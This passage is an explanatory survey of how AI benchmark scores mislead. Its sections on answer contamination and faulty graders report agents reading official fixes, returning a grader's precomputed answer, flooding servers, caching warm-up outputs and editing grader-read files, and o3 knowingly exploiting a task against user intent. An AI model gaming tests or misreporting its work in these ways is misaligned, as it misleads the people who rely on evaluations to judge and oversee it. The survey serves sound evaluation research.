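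Gemini 3 correctly matched two of ARC's ten colours to their numbers, which would be hard to do by guessing. This is good evidence that it had seen ARC puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it was trained on huge numbers of imitations. A model trained on a million imitations would know the colour code, but so would a model that had only read the public puzzles and published code for solving them, so knowing the colour code does little to distinguish between these explanations. Knowing that 3 means green also isn't enough to solve a puzzle. To find out how much a model depends on familiar material, someone would have to test it on puzzles that use the same ideas but look different.

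### Answers found during the run

An agent with access to files or the internet can also look for the answer while it takes the test. CAISI calls this "solution contamination" and points out that it can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model, so checking the training data won't detect it.

The best-known cases come from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents fix bugs in real software. People have already fixed these bugs, and an agent may be able to read the official fix if its copy of the project's change history includes changes made after the bug was reported. It may also find the fix online. In CAISI's 2025 review of 498 tasks from one version of the benchmark, OpenAI's o3 passed two tasks after reading newer code. Claude Opus 4 looked at some later changes, but CAISI found no case in which it had read the official fix.

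Such cases became much more common in 2026. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They used language models as judges, with a second judge challenging the first one's verdict. They called a pass "unearned" if the agent had not solved the task in the intended way. An unearned pass was also a "violation" if there was evidence that the agent had deliberately used an exploit or misrepresented its work in a way that was relevant to the grade. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench, most violations involved the agent reading the fix in the project's history.

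| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The low figures for the newest models don't necessarily mean that they are better behaved. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet or the project history, so some may have had fewer opportunities for violations. The set of tasks compared also changed, because a model that stops copying may fail a task, which removes that task from the comparison. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those. But the change in tasks explains only a small part of the drop for Fable 5.1, since Fable 5 had violations on 67% of the 36 tasks that both models passed.

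An agent that copies an answer may still be able to solve the task without it. In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent copied the official fix from the project's history. Luo and colleagues removed the fix, and agents in new runs solved the problem legitimately. In another benchmark, three models passed a robot-reconstruction task by finding a published description of the robot. Each model then made three more attempts without internet access, and only one of the nine succeeded. The original passes looked equally good in both tasks, so distinguishing them required a second test without access to the answer.

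Looking things up is also a useful skill, and on a test of web research it may be the intended one. It is a problem when people interpret the score as evidence of something else. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks and found the highest rate of problems on Frontier Science, where agents are supposed to work out the answers to scientific questions. They judged the score misleading in 331 of 494 runs (67%), usually because the agent had found the paper that the question came from and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the source scored 0.850 on average, and the others scored 0.403. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. The 67% could also be an underestimate, because the method missed 9 of the 38 cases of copying in a set of 53 runs that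 Shao and colleagues had labelled by hand.

### Faulty graders

A grader usually checks something simpler than what the designers care about. For example, the designers may want an agent to fix a bug, while the grader only checks whether the program passes certain tests. An agent can exploit this difference by passing the tests without fixing the bug, and some agents interfere with the grader itself.

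*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, describes a task in which o3 had to write a program that did a calculation quickly. Instead, o3's program found and returned the correct answer that the grader had already computed, and stopped the grader from timing it properly. METR found exploits of this general kind in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. They were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in one RE-Bench task o3 eventually used an exploit in every run. METR suggests that seeing the whole scoring function may have made o3 more likely to think of exploiting it, but RE-Bench is also harder and uses a different harness.

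METR had tested its tasks on people beforehand, partly to make the tasks hard to cheat on. These testers were paid more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who used an exploit like o3's. Human testing would therefore have given little warning of what o3 would do.

CAISI found a fault in CVE-Bench, where an agent has to attack a server through a particular known weakness. The grader checked whether the attack had the right effect, such as making the server stop responding, so several models passed by overwhelming the server instead of using the weakness. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that at least 4.8% of the runs on CAISI's version of the benchmark succeeded by cheating. On CAISI's version of SWE-bench, 0.2% of runs succeeded by gaming the grader.

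These figures depend on which exploits the agents happened to find, and the benchmarks may have many more. Luo and colleagues report that BenchJack, a tool that looks for faults in benchmarks, got almost perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), the paper about BenchJack, traces many of the faults to a few recurring design mistakes. Often the agent and the grader run in the same place, so the agent can alter the grader, or the grader determines whether the agent passed by reading a file that the agent can edit. A high score on those nine benchmarks is therefore poor evidence until someone has checked how the agent got it. The leaderboards may still be accurate, since ordinary agents may not have used these faults.

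An agent can sometimes score well without doing anything. Shao and colleagues found that the benchmark WildClawBench had given full marks to an empty submission. When they checked that the submission was valid before scoring it, the score fell from 1 to 0.

### How much scores change

Cheating probably had its largest effect on a published result in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is roughly how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. When METR counted the attempts that involved cheating as failures, as it normally does, the time horizon was 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13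 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because few of the most informative long tasks remained. METR did not consider any of these estimates reliable.

If METR treats cheating as failure, it can underestimate a model that could have completed the task honestly. Treating cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR can find out what the model can do on those tasks only by fixing them and running the model again.

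Scores on other benchmarks hardly change when exploits are discounted. *OWE-Bench* (2026) reviewed all 2,912 runs on its leaderboard, which covers 14 models and 26 long engineering tasks. It set eight scores to zero because the agent had used an exploit. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 percentage points, and the ranking stayed the same. The benchmark's grader runs offline, separately from the agent, and keeps the test data hidden. Shao and colleagues also found no misleading runs in five of the groups they audited. So it would be a mistake to assume that exploits explain most high scores, although these reviews could have missed some.

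*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model the institute checked had sometimes tried to cheat in its hacking tests. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. AISI believes that none of this cheating has inflated its published results, because its staff review the runs by hand. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often.

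### Exploits and clever solutions

It can be hard to say whether an unexpected solution is an exploit. METR notes that even an expert may have to read the code carefully to tell a clever optimisation from a trick that works only on the test.

One way to judge a high score is to ask whether the result would satisfy someone who needed the job done. Shao and colleagues describe a speed test that ran each program once as a warm-up and then timed it on the same inputs. An agent wrote a program that saved its answers during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run. Saving answers is a standard programming technique, and nothing in the code looks dishonest. But the program would be no faster on new inputs, so the measured speed is worthless to anyone who wants a fast program.

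Shao and colleagues' example of a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts a list in order, is less clear. The task was to find an efficient one, and the agent submitted the best published design. They count the full score as misleading because the agent didn't discover anything. This is reasonable if the benchmark is supposed to measure discovery. But the network works, and an engineer who needed one would be right to look it up.

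People disagree about such cases even when they have the whole record. In Luo and colleagues' study, two authors independently labelled 39 passing runs and disagreed on five about whether the pass was legitimate. The study's "unearned" category also includes an agent that wrote seven working tests, as asked, but put them in the wrong file. That broke the rules of the task, but it doesn't show that the agent couldn't write tests.

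### Knowing and unwitting exploits

The *Background* to CAISI's review argues that the evaluator's intention matters for measurement, not the model's. A score earned through an exploit is misleading even if the agent thought it was doing what the designers wanted. But what the agent thought it was doing does affect what the run shows about its understanding.

After o3 planned to return the grader's own answer, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 out of 10 times. The question could have prompted that answer, but o3 didn't always answer this way. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted. This suggests that o3 understood what the task required and did something else. The run gives no evidence that o3 could write a fast program, but it would also be wrong to say it misunderstood the assignment.

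Other cases may be honest mistakes. One METR task allowed only a few programming operations, and models often got very high scores by using forbidden ones that the grader failed to catch. METR couldn't tell whether the models had broken the rule on purpose or forgotten it. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some models may have misunderstood the rules. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it didn't know it was cheating. Its reasoning may not help either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there.

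## Success by a rule other than the intended one

An agent that doesn't cheat can still pass by using an *unintended rule*, or shortcut, which gives the right answers on the cases it meets but isn't the rule the designers intended. This can be harder to notice than an exploit because the record of the run shows no misconduct. Researchers have found unintended rules by checking what a system responds to, changing the task, and asking the system which rule it used.

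### Pinball without flippers

A neural network trained on the Atari game Pinball scored higher than human players. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) traced the network's decisions backwards to calculate how much each pixel on the screen contributed. After long training, the decisions depended mostly on the pixels showing a few high-scoring switches. The flippers, which players normally use to keep the ball in play, had almost no influence.

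When they watched the games, they saw why. The network moved the ball over a switch four times to activate a score multiplier, then kept nudging the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a switch and scored indefinitely. A real pinball machine stops this by "tilting" after a few hard shoves, but the network had learned to nudge only as much as the Atari version allowed.

The network's nudging is close to an exploit because it relies on a weakness in the game's tilt mechanism. But nudging is a legal move, and Lapuschkin and colleagues call it a rational choice for a player who only wants points. The score is good evidence that the network can get points in this version of the game, but poor evidence that it can play pinball. Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the network to do badly if an update limited nudging, but they did not test it on an altered game.

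Lapuschkin and colleagues used altered pictures to test a program that labelled photographs. The program and a rival neural network both recognised horses very accurately, but the program mostly used the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Cutting off the tag gave the program much lower confidence in the label "horse" and hardly affected the rival. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the program changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The tags had gone unnoticed because the collection had 9,963 pictures and people rarely look through all of them.

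### Running past the coin

A well-known case of an agent learning the wrong rule comes from CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. It learned to reach the coin reliably. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

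Moving the coin showed that the agent's rule was not "get the coin", but left at least two other rules it might have been following, "move right" and "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues therefore made levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going every time, so "move right" fits its behaviour better.

Two components of the same agent learned different unintended rules. During training, one component, the critic, estimates how much reward is coming, and the other, which chooses actions, learns from these estimates. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. Someone who examined only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

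The score on the altered levels can also overstate an agent's understanding. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the game, an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.1% of the altered levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. An agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident, and *CoinRun* suggests that the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Better evidence than the score is a recording in which the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An agent trained by another method went back for the coin in the same situation.

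The standard agent's error came mostly from its training levels, where the coin was always at the end. In those levels, an agent that runs right gets as much reward as one that looks for the coin, so the reward doesn't favour the intended rule. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere.

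### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Language models can state a rule in words, so researchers can compare the rule with the answer. The most detailed study of this kind uses ConceptARC, which Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Melanie Mitchell published in 2023. Its puzzles use pairs of coloured grids, as ARC-AGI-1 does, but each is built around one of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks. The designers meant them to be easy for people.

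In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave the tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had to return an answer grid and the rule behind it. The grids were either text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour, or images. For comparison, the researchers used unpublished answers from the people in the 2023 study, who had seen images.

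An answer grid counted as correct only if every cell was right. The researchers judged the rules separately, by hand. They labeled a rule "correct-intended" if it matched the designers' idea, "correct-unintended" if it worked on the example pairs in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not work on them. One person classified each rule and another reviewed it. To check how much the labels depended on the judge, four people independently classified the same 192 rules. Pairs of judges agreed 84.8% of the time on average, so the categories are usable but some cases are debatable.

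In one puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells, with each colour represented by a digit, and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often and return the one with the second smallest digit. For the row 2, 5, 8, this gives the correct answer, 5. For the row 5, 2, 8, the correct answer is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5. The rule worked on the examples and the test grid because the middle colour in each happened to have the second smallest digit.

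Another example comes from the "extract objects" group, where the solver has to isolate one copy of a repeating pattern. A person would presumably look for the object that repeats. o3's rule was a procedure:

1. Find the most common colour and call it the background.
2. Delete the background cells from each row and close the gaps.
3. Find the shortest stretch that produces the whole row when repeated, and keep one copy of it.
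4. Remove empty rows, then look for the shortest block of rows that repeats, and keep one copy of that.

This rule gives the right result on the examples without using any notion of an object. It would presumably fail if the object had a background-coloured hole, because the second step would delete the hole and push the object's cells together.

Other unintended rules were simpler. In one puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That rule would have worked on all of the puzzle's test grids, so correct answers could not have shown that the rule was unintended. In another puzzle, the answer seemed to be a line either at the top or on the right. A model that picked up this pattern but guessed between the two positions would be right about half the time.

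### How often correct answers rested on other rules

These are the results when the models could write and run Python code. The last four columns divide up the correct grids in each row.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
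| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| People, images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

When given the tasks as text, o3 got slightly more grids right than people did. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people.

The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify 18.8% of the human rules. Some were unclear, and some people had not given a real answer. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, the human share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people who write vague explanations may still have had the right idea, but it can't be ruled out from the study's data. The study also has no rules from people who got the grid wrong.

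The percentages let us estimate a likelihood ratio for o3, if we count stating the intended rule as having the concept. With text inputs, o3 stated the intended rule on 275 of the 480 tasks and got 264 of those grids right, or 96%. It stated some other rule on 202 tasks and still got 99 grids right, or 49%. A correct grid therefore multiplies the odds that o3 had the intended rule by about 2, which raises the probability from 58% to 73%. This ratio is close to the 1.9 for the weak test in the invented example earlier. Many unintended rules fail on ConceptARC's test grids, but a single correct answer is still much weaker evidence of the intended rule than it seems.

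These findings rely on the rules the models stated, which matched the answer grids in more than 90% of cases. That doesn't prove that a model reached its answer by the rule it gave. When the researchers gave each model 48 of the tasks three times, the stated rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, even though the overall rates were stable. So a model may not have one fixed rule for a puzzle, since it can find the intended rule on one attempt and a shortcut on the next.

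### Right rules with wrong answers

The same study has clear cases of the opposite error, in which a model stated the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. When the puzzles were images, o3's share of correct grids fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule on 40% of the tasks. It also stated the intended rule for 27.6% of its wrong answers. The gap was larger for Gemini, which got 5.8% of the grids right and stated the intended rule on 23.5% of the tasks.

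Much of the trouble seems to have come from misreading the grids. The models misjudged the size of a grid, put objects slightly out of place or confused colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of the o3 answers they could assess, and in 77% of Gemini's. When o3 had the intended rule, it got about half of the grids right with images, compared with 96% with text. For o3, a wrong grid is therefore much weaker evidence of a missing concept with images than with text.

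Some models also lost points for formatting, which has nothing to do with abstract reasoning. Without Python, Claude scored 60.2% on the text puzzles, but its score rose to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids with brackets, commas or other unrequested formatting.

The length of the answer may also affect scores. On counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single row or column, o3 scored 80% with text and people scored 61%. On "clean up" puzzles, where the solver has to remove stray marks and reproduce everything else, o3 scored 46.7% and people scored 89%. A solver could know what to remove and still make a mistake copying a large grid. But copying mistakes probably explain only part of o3's low score, because "clean up" was also one of the groups where the models relied most on unintended rules.

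### Newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced the models in this study, and its 2026 revision does not repeat the rule analysis on newer ones. Two other 2026 studies tested later models in different ways.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts, and used it to make 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each. They tested only open-weight models. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 86.7% of the original ConceptARC grids but only 63.5% of the new ones. The researchers judged the new puzzles no harder than the old ones, and suspect that some models had seen ConceptARC in training because it has been public since 2023.

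That suspicion is reasonable, but differences in the new puzzles' style may also have lowered scores. Qwen's score on counting fell from 91% to 33%. Mondorf and colleagues point out that the new puzzles show counts as coloured stripes over the input grid, which may be harder to work out than the separate bars in most of the originals.

Qwen got at least one of the ten test grids right on 93% of the puzzles, but all ten on only 23%. Impossible puzzles probably don't explain most of the failures, because Mondorf and colleagues had checked by hand that the examples determined the rule, and at least one model solved all ten grids for 69% of the puzzles. With only one test grid per puzzle, Qwen would have received credit for many rules that it could not apply consistently. But some of these failures may be slips rather than wrong rules. A model that had the right rule and a 10% chance of a mistake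 on each grid would get all ten right only about 35% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues did not judge stated rules, so their scores cannot distinguish slips from wrong rules.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Besides producing the usual answer grid, each model had to use the puzzle's rule in five ways: write a program for it, say which of five new pairs followed it, invent a new pair, repair a broken pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models got 84% to 89% of the answer grids right, but passed all five other tests on only 38% to 58% of the puzzles. Kimi K2.5, one of the Chinese models, had the lowest grid score, 63.4%, but did about as well as Claude on the five tests together.

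Part of the drop is expected by chance, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it again. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while repeating one kind of test five times exposed one in 20.2%. Testing different uses of a rule therefore exposes some additional failures, but repeating one kind of test is enough to expose most of them. The models mostly ran with low reasoning effort and might have done better with more.

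### When several rules fit the examples

One could object that an "unintended" rule is only a rule the designers didn't prefer. Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and if a model's rule fits every example, the model has done what the puzzle required. Beger and colleagues partly agree, and say they do not consider such rules incorrect.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in a maze with a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the line was in the way. Going to the yellow object and going to the line had always earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not have learned from the reward which one the designers intended.

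Even people who study ARC puzzles closely can disagree about what a rule covers. In one puzzle, each row of a 3 by 3 grid has one grey cell, and its position determines the row's new colour. Two research groups wrote programs to generate more puzzles like it. One kept the 3 by 3 format, while the other allowed wider grids, divided each row into three regions and chose the colour by which region contained the grey cell. Both versions fit the examples. Beger, Yi and Mitchell found that only about 3% of the models' programs passed when tested on puzzles from the broader set of generators. This does not mean that the models understood only 3% of the rules, because nobody could have inferred the broader versions from the examples.

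The intended rule is usually more than the designer's personal preference. ARC puzzles are designed for solvers who prefer simple rules built from basic notions such as objects, number and shape, and people who see only the examples tend to arrive at the same rule. For 476 of the 480 ConceptARC tasks, at least one person in the human study stated the intended rule. This shows that people other than the designer can find the intended rule, though it doesn't prove that the rule is the only reasonable one.

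Some unintended rules are also objectively fragile. The digits in the text version are arbitrary labels for colours, so a rule that sorts them will break if someone swaps the labels. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. They think the model relied too heavily on the usual digits. It may have used number-based shortcuts or just had more trouble reading unfamiliar symbols, and the test doesn't distinguish between these.

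*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner test. Each puzzle gives the model a set of trains, each labeled as going east or not. The model has to give a short logical rule that captures the underlying pattern, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual grader only checks that the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so a list such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east" and so on would pass. Helff and colleagues then renamed the trains and cars and changed nothing else. A real rule still works, but the list fails because it refers to names that no longer exist.

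They found such answers from models in the GPT-5 family and from Olmo 3, but none from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. GPT-5-mini produced none with low reasoning effort, 32 with medium and 84 with high. One GPT-5 answer was written as a rule, but its condition only listed particular cars. The weak grader partly explains these answers, as it does the exploits described earlier. But they aren't a reasonable alternative to the designers' rule, because the model gave a list when asked for a pattern.

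The objection also predicts that a model that merely prefers a different rule will apply that rule consistently. Beger, Yi and Mitchell checked this on puzzles where a model had written a program that worked on all of the original grids but then got one of the other tests wrong. The wrong answer matched the program's output only 21% of the time, so a consistent alternative rule explains at most about a fifth of these errors. The rest could be slips, or the model could have inferred a new rule each time, since every test began a fresh conversation. In either case, one correct grid is a poor predictor of what the model will do with the next one.

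More examples can reduce the ambiguity. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on their puzzles. It got all ten test grids right on 2% of the puzzles with three examples per puzzle, and on 58% with 24. They suggest that the network had been learning partial rules or shortcuts that three examples could not rule out, although more training data would probably help for other reasons too.

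Whether an unintended rule matters therefore depends on what someone wants to infer from the pass. Claude's rule about the second smallest digit is evidence that the model can find a rule that fits, but not that it understands what "middle" means, because the rule would fail if the digits came in a different order.

### Shortcuts in people

The comparison between o3's 27% and people's 7% is open to doubt because the two groups did not do quite the same task. The human participants in the ConceptARC study saw coloured images, so the order of the digits could not have misled them. Nobody has tested whether people would use number-based shortcuts if they had to work from the text version. People do use shortcuts, so it may also seem unfair to count shortcuts against models. Beger and colleagues reply that they aim to question the inference from a high score to humanlike reasoning, which other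 researchers had drawn from scores on the text version. This is a good reason to question what the score shows, but it does not resolve the doubt about the comparison.

The digits may not be the whole explanation, however. When o3 saw images, 19.3% of its correct grids still came with an unintended rule, nearly the same share as with text. It could use Python to turn an image back into numbers, though, so the image version didn't remove the digits completely. People's rules also mentioned objects, shapes and lines more often than the models' rules did, and cells, rows and values less often. This was true even when the people's rules were unintended or incorrect. The researchers chose the words to count after reading the rules, and they call this analysis preliminary.

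People make mistakes about rules, and models often accept the resulting wrong answers as correct. Beger, Yi and Mitchell wrote 50 new puzzles and showed the models wrong answers that people had given or designed. GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of them, and the other models accepted 60% or more. The models were generally much better at rejecting wrong answers made by changing the colour of part of a grid or by pairing a grid with the wrong output.

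Designers who tried a puzzle on people first would probably miss many of the shortcuts that models take, because people don't seem to take the same ones. Only 3.2% of people's correct ConceptARC grids came with a clearly unintended rule, so a designer who tested the "middle colour" puzzle on a few volunteers would probably have seen nothing wrong with it.

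## Replay analysis and what it has found

The ConceptARC study found unintended rules by asking each model to write its rule down. Agents that play games or fix programs often write down their ideas without being asked, in the text they produce before each action. *Replay analysis* is the study of these records to find out how an agent reached its result. It can reveal a wrong rule before anyone designs an altered task on which that rule fails, and it can reveal a correct idea in a run that scored zero.

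### What a replay needs to contain

Replay analysis needs a full log, not just a video of the game. Kirgis and colleagues divide a full log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, such as the task instructions, the tools and the harness settings. For each step, the execution includes what the agent observed, its *reasoning trace* (the text the model writes while deciding what to do), the action it chose and the environment's response. The outputs are the agent's final submission, what the grader received, the rule the grader applied and its decision.

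An agent's steps alone may show that it did something clever. To judge whether it cheated, an analyst also needs its instructions, because the same action can be allowed in one task and forbidden in another. Reconstructing those instructions can take some work, since they may come from the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider.

The online viewer for ARC-AGI-3 has fields for the score, the model and the harness configuration, and people can step through a run beside its reasoning log. ARC Prize's benchmarking harness also saves the model's responses. However, *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents develop games, reports that frontier models generally don't provide their raw reasoning, so its analysts worked from summaries, tool calls, code edits and outcomes.

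### Watching, rerunning and rescoring

"Replay" refers to several operations. The simplest is watching or reading the recorded run, which shows what the agent did and wrote, but not what it would have done under different conditions.

An analyst can also replay the recorded actions in the environment without the model. If the game always responds the same way to the same actions, this recreates the run exactly, so the analyst can measure things that nobody recorded the first time. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, listed 354 rules of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games and added code to the games that detects when each rule takes effect. They could then replay recorded games to tell whether a player had worked out a rule before or after first encountering it.

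A model may act differently when it is rerun, but rerunning it is usually the only way to find out what caused a failure. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) explain in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that, to identify causes, they would have had to save the agent and its environment at each error, correct the error and continue from there. They couldn't afford this, so their results show which errors tend to accompany failure, but not which ones cause it.

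Rescoring means applying a grader to a stored run. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents a benchmark that allows this. Agents answer questions about sensor readings from buildings, and the grader checks both the final answer and the steps, such as whether the agent queried the right sensor and took account of a change in the user's request. Of 216 runs that failed the full check, 123 had passed the check on the final answer, so grading only the answer would have counted them as successes.

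### How ARC Prize read 160 replays

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the private ARC-AGI-3 games and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Scores this low give almost no idea of what went wrong. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published that May, describes a study of 160 replays of the two models on the public games. ARC Prize worked in five steps:

1. It collected the actions and reasoning from every public-game run by the two models.
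2. It wrote a strategy for each game to serve as the correct answer.
3. It had a coding agent, Codex or Claude Code, compare the model's reasoning with the strategy and look for failures.
4. It compared the findings across games for each model, and then between the models.
5. A person checked the findings by hand.

Without the written strategies, the coding agent would have had to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game before it could judge whether the player had understood them. But a strategy usually describes one way to win, and a coding agent told to look for failures will probably find some. ARC Prize's article doesn't report how many of the coding agent's findings passed the human check, or how many runs showed each kind of failure, so its examples are good evidence that these failures happen but weak evidence of how often.

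### Missed connections and false analogies

The most common failure was what ARC Prize calls "true local effect, false world model". The model identified what an action did but not how it helped solve the game. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a target at the top left of the screen. By step 4, Opus had identified that one control rotated the bucket, and by step 6 it had seen another control pour or dip paint. It never combined these into a plan. In cn04, where the player has to fit shapes together, Opus had found the right kind of move by step 23, which was to rotate a shape and then place it. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was wrongly treating changes in the top row of the screen as progress.

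Opus scored 0% in both games, as would an agent that had learned nothing. But the replays show that it had learned some of the controls and, in cn04, had found a correct idea and then lost it. These details would be useful to someone trying to improve the model, and they can't be seen from the score.

Models also failed by mistaking an unfamiliar game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, and interpreted cd82 in terms of falling sand and the colour-filling puzzle Flood-It. ARC Prize attributes these mistakes to the models' training data and says the analogies came to determine the models' actions.

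This explanation is plausible, but analogies are also common in winning runs. Liu and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud as they played, and found analogies to things outside the game in 26% of 144 winning human runs and 22% of 119 winning runs by language models with specially built harnesses. One of these agents compared a game to peg solitaire. A human player thought an object was a teleporting pipe from the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it didn't work. The problem may therefore be less that players make analogies than that they keep them after the game has contradicted them. Testing this would require comparing how often losing and winning players abandon a failed analogy, which neither study does.

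### A level won on a false theory

ARC Prize's most instructive example is Opus playing ka59. Opus correctly read the layout of the first level, which has two characters and two target outlines, and cleared it in 37 actions. This looked like a clear success, but Opus wrongly believed that clicking teleported the character it was controlling.

ARC Prize mentions that the player can switch to the second character, so a click probably passes control from one character to the other. If so, the two theories are hard to tell apart on an easy level, because under both the player clicks somewhere and then controls a character there. ARC Prize calls the win a coincidence, in which the agent misread the control but the level was easy enough to win anyway.

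The second level required the real mechanic, which involves matching shapes and pushing. Opus's theory became "click each target to fill it", and the run never recovered, scoring 2.04% on the game. The first win may have made things worse because it seemed to confirm the theory.

A reader who knew the rules could have spotted the false theory in the reasoning trace during level 1. Someone who saw only the score could not have detected it until level 2, and would have missed it if the game had ended after level 1. The run shows that an agent can clear level 1 without the right idea, so a pass there is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. We can't estimate from one run how often this would happen.

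A wrong theory can fit much more evidence than this. *Kepler* (2026) describes an agent that wrote an explicit model of the game sp80 and beat five of its six levels. According to the agent's notebook, the model correctly reproduced 4,655 of 4,670 recorded changes in the game, or 99.7%. The agent then searched about 410 million configurations for a solution to the last level and found none. Its model lacked a rule about how objects deflect. Saved animation frames later revealed the rule, and earlier records had also contained clues to it. *Kepler* therefore proposes measuring how long an agent takes to get from a failed prediction to a tested repair of its model, which would not reward searching harder under the wrong rules.

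ARC Prize groups ka59 with ar25, a game about mirrored movement, under the heading "solved the level, didn't learn the game". The two cases seem different to me. Opus passed in ka59 without understanding, but in ar25 it understood the mirroring by step 4 and won the first level with a correct theory. In level 2 it discovered the new feature, a mirror axis that the player can move, at step 227. It then failed to build on or keep this understanding, drifted into imaginary rules about punching holes and needing a flip, and ended with 0.15%. An analyst who read only the end of the ar25 replay would have underestimated how much Opus had worked out.

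### Different errors behind similar scores

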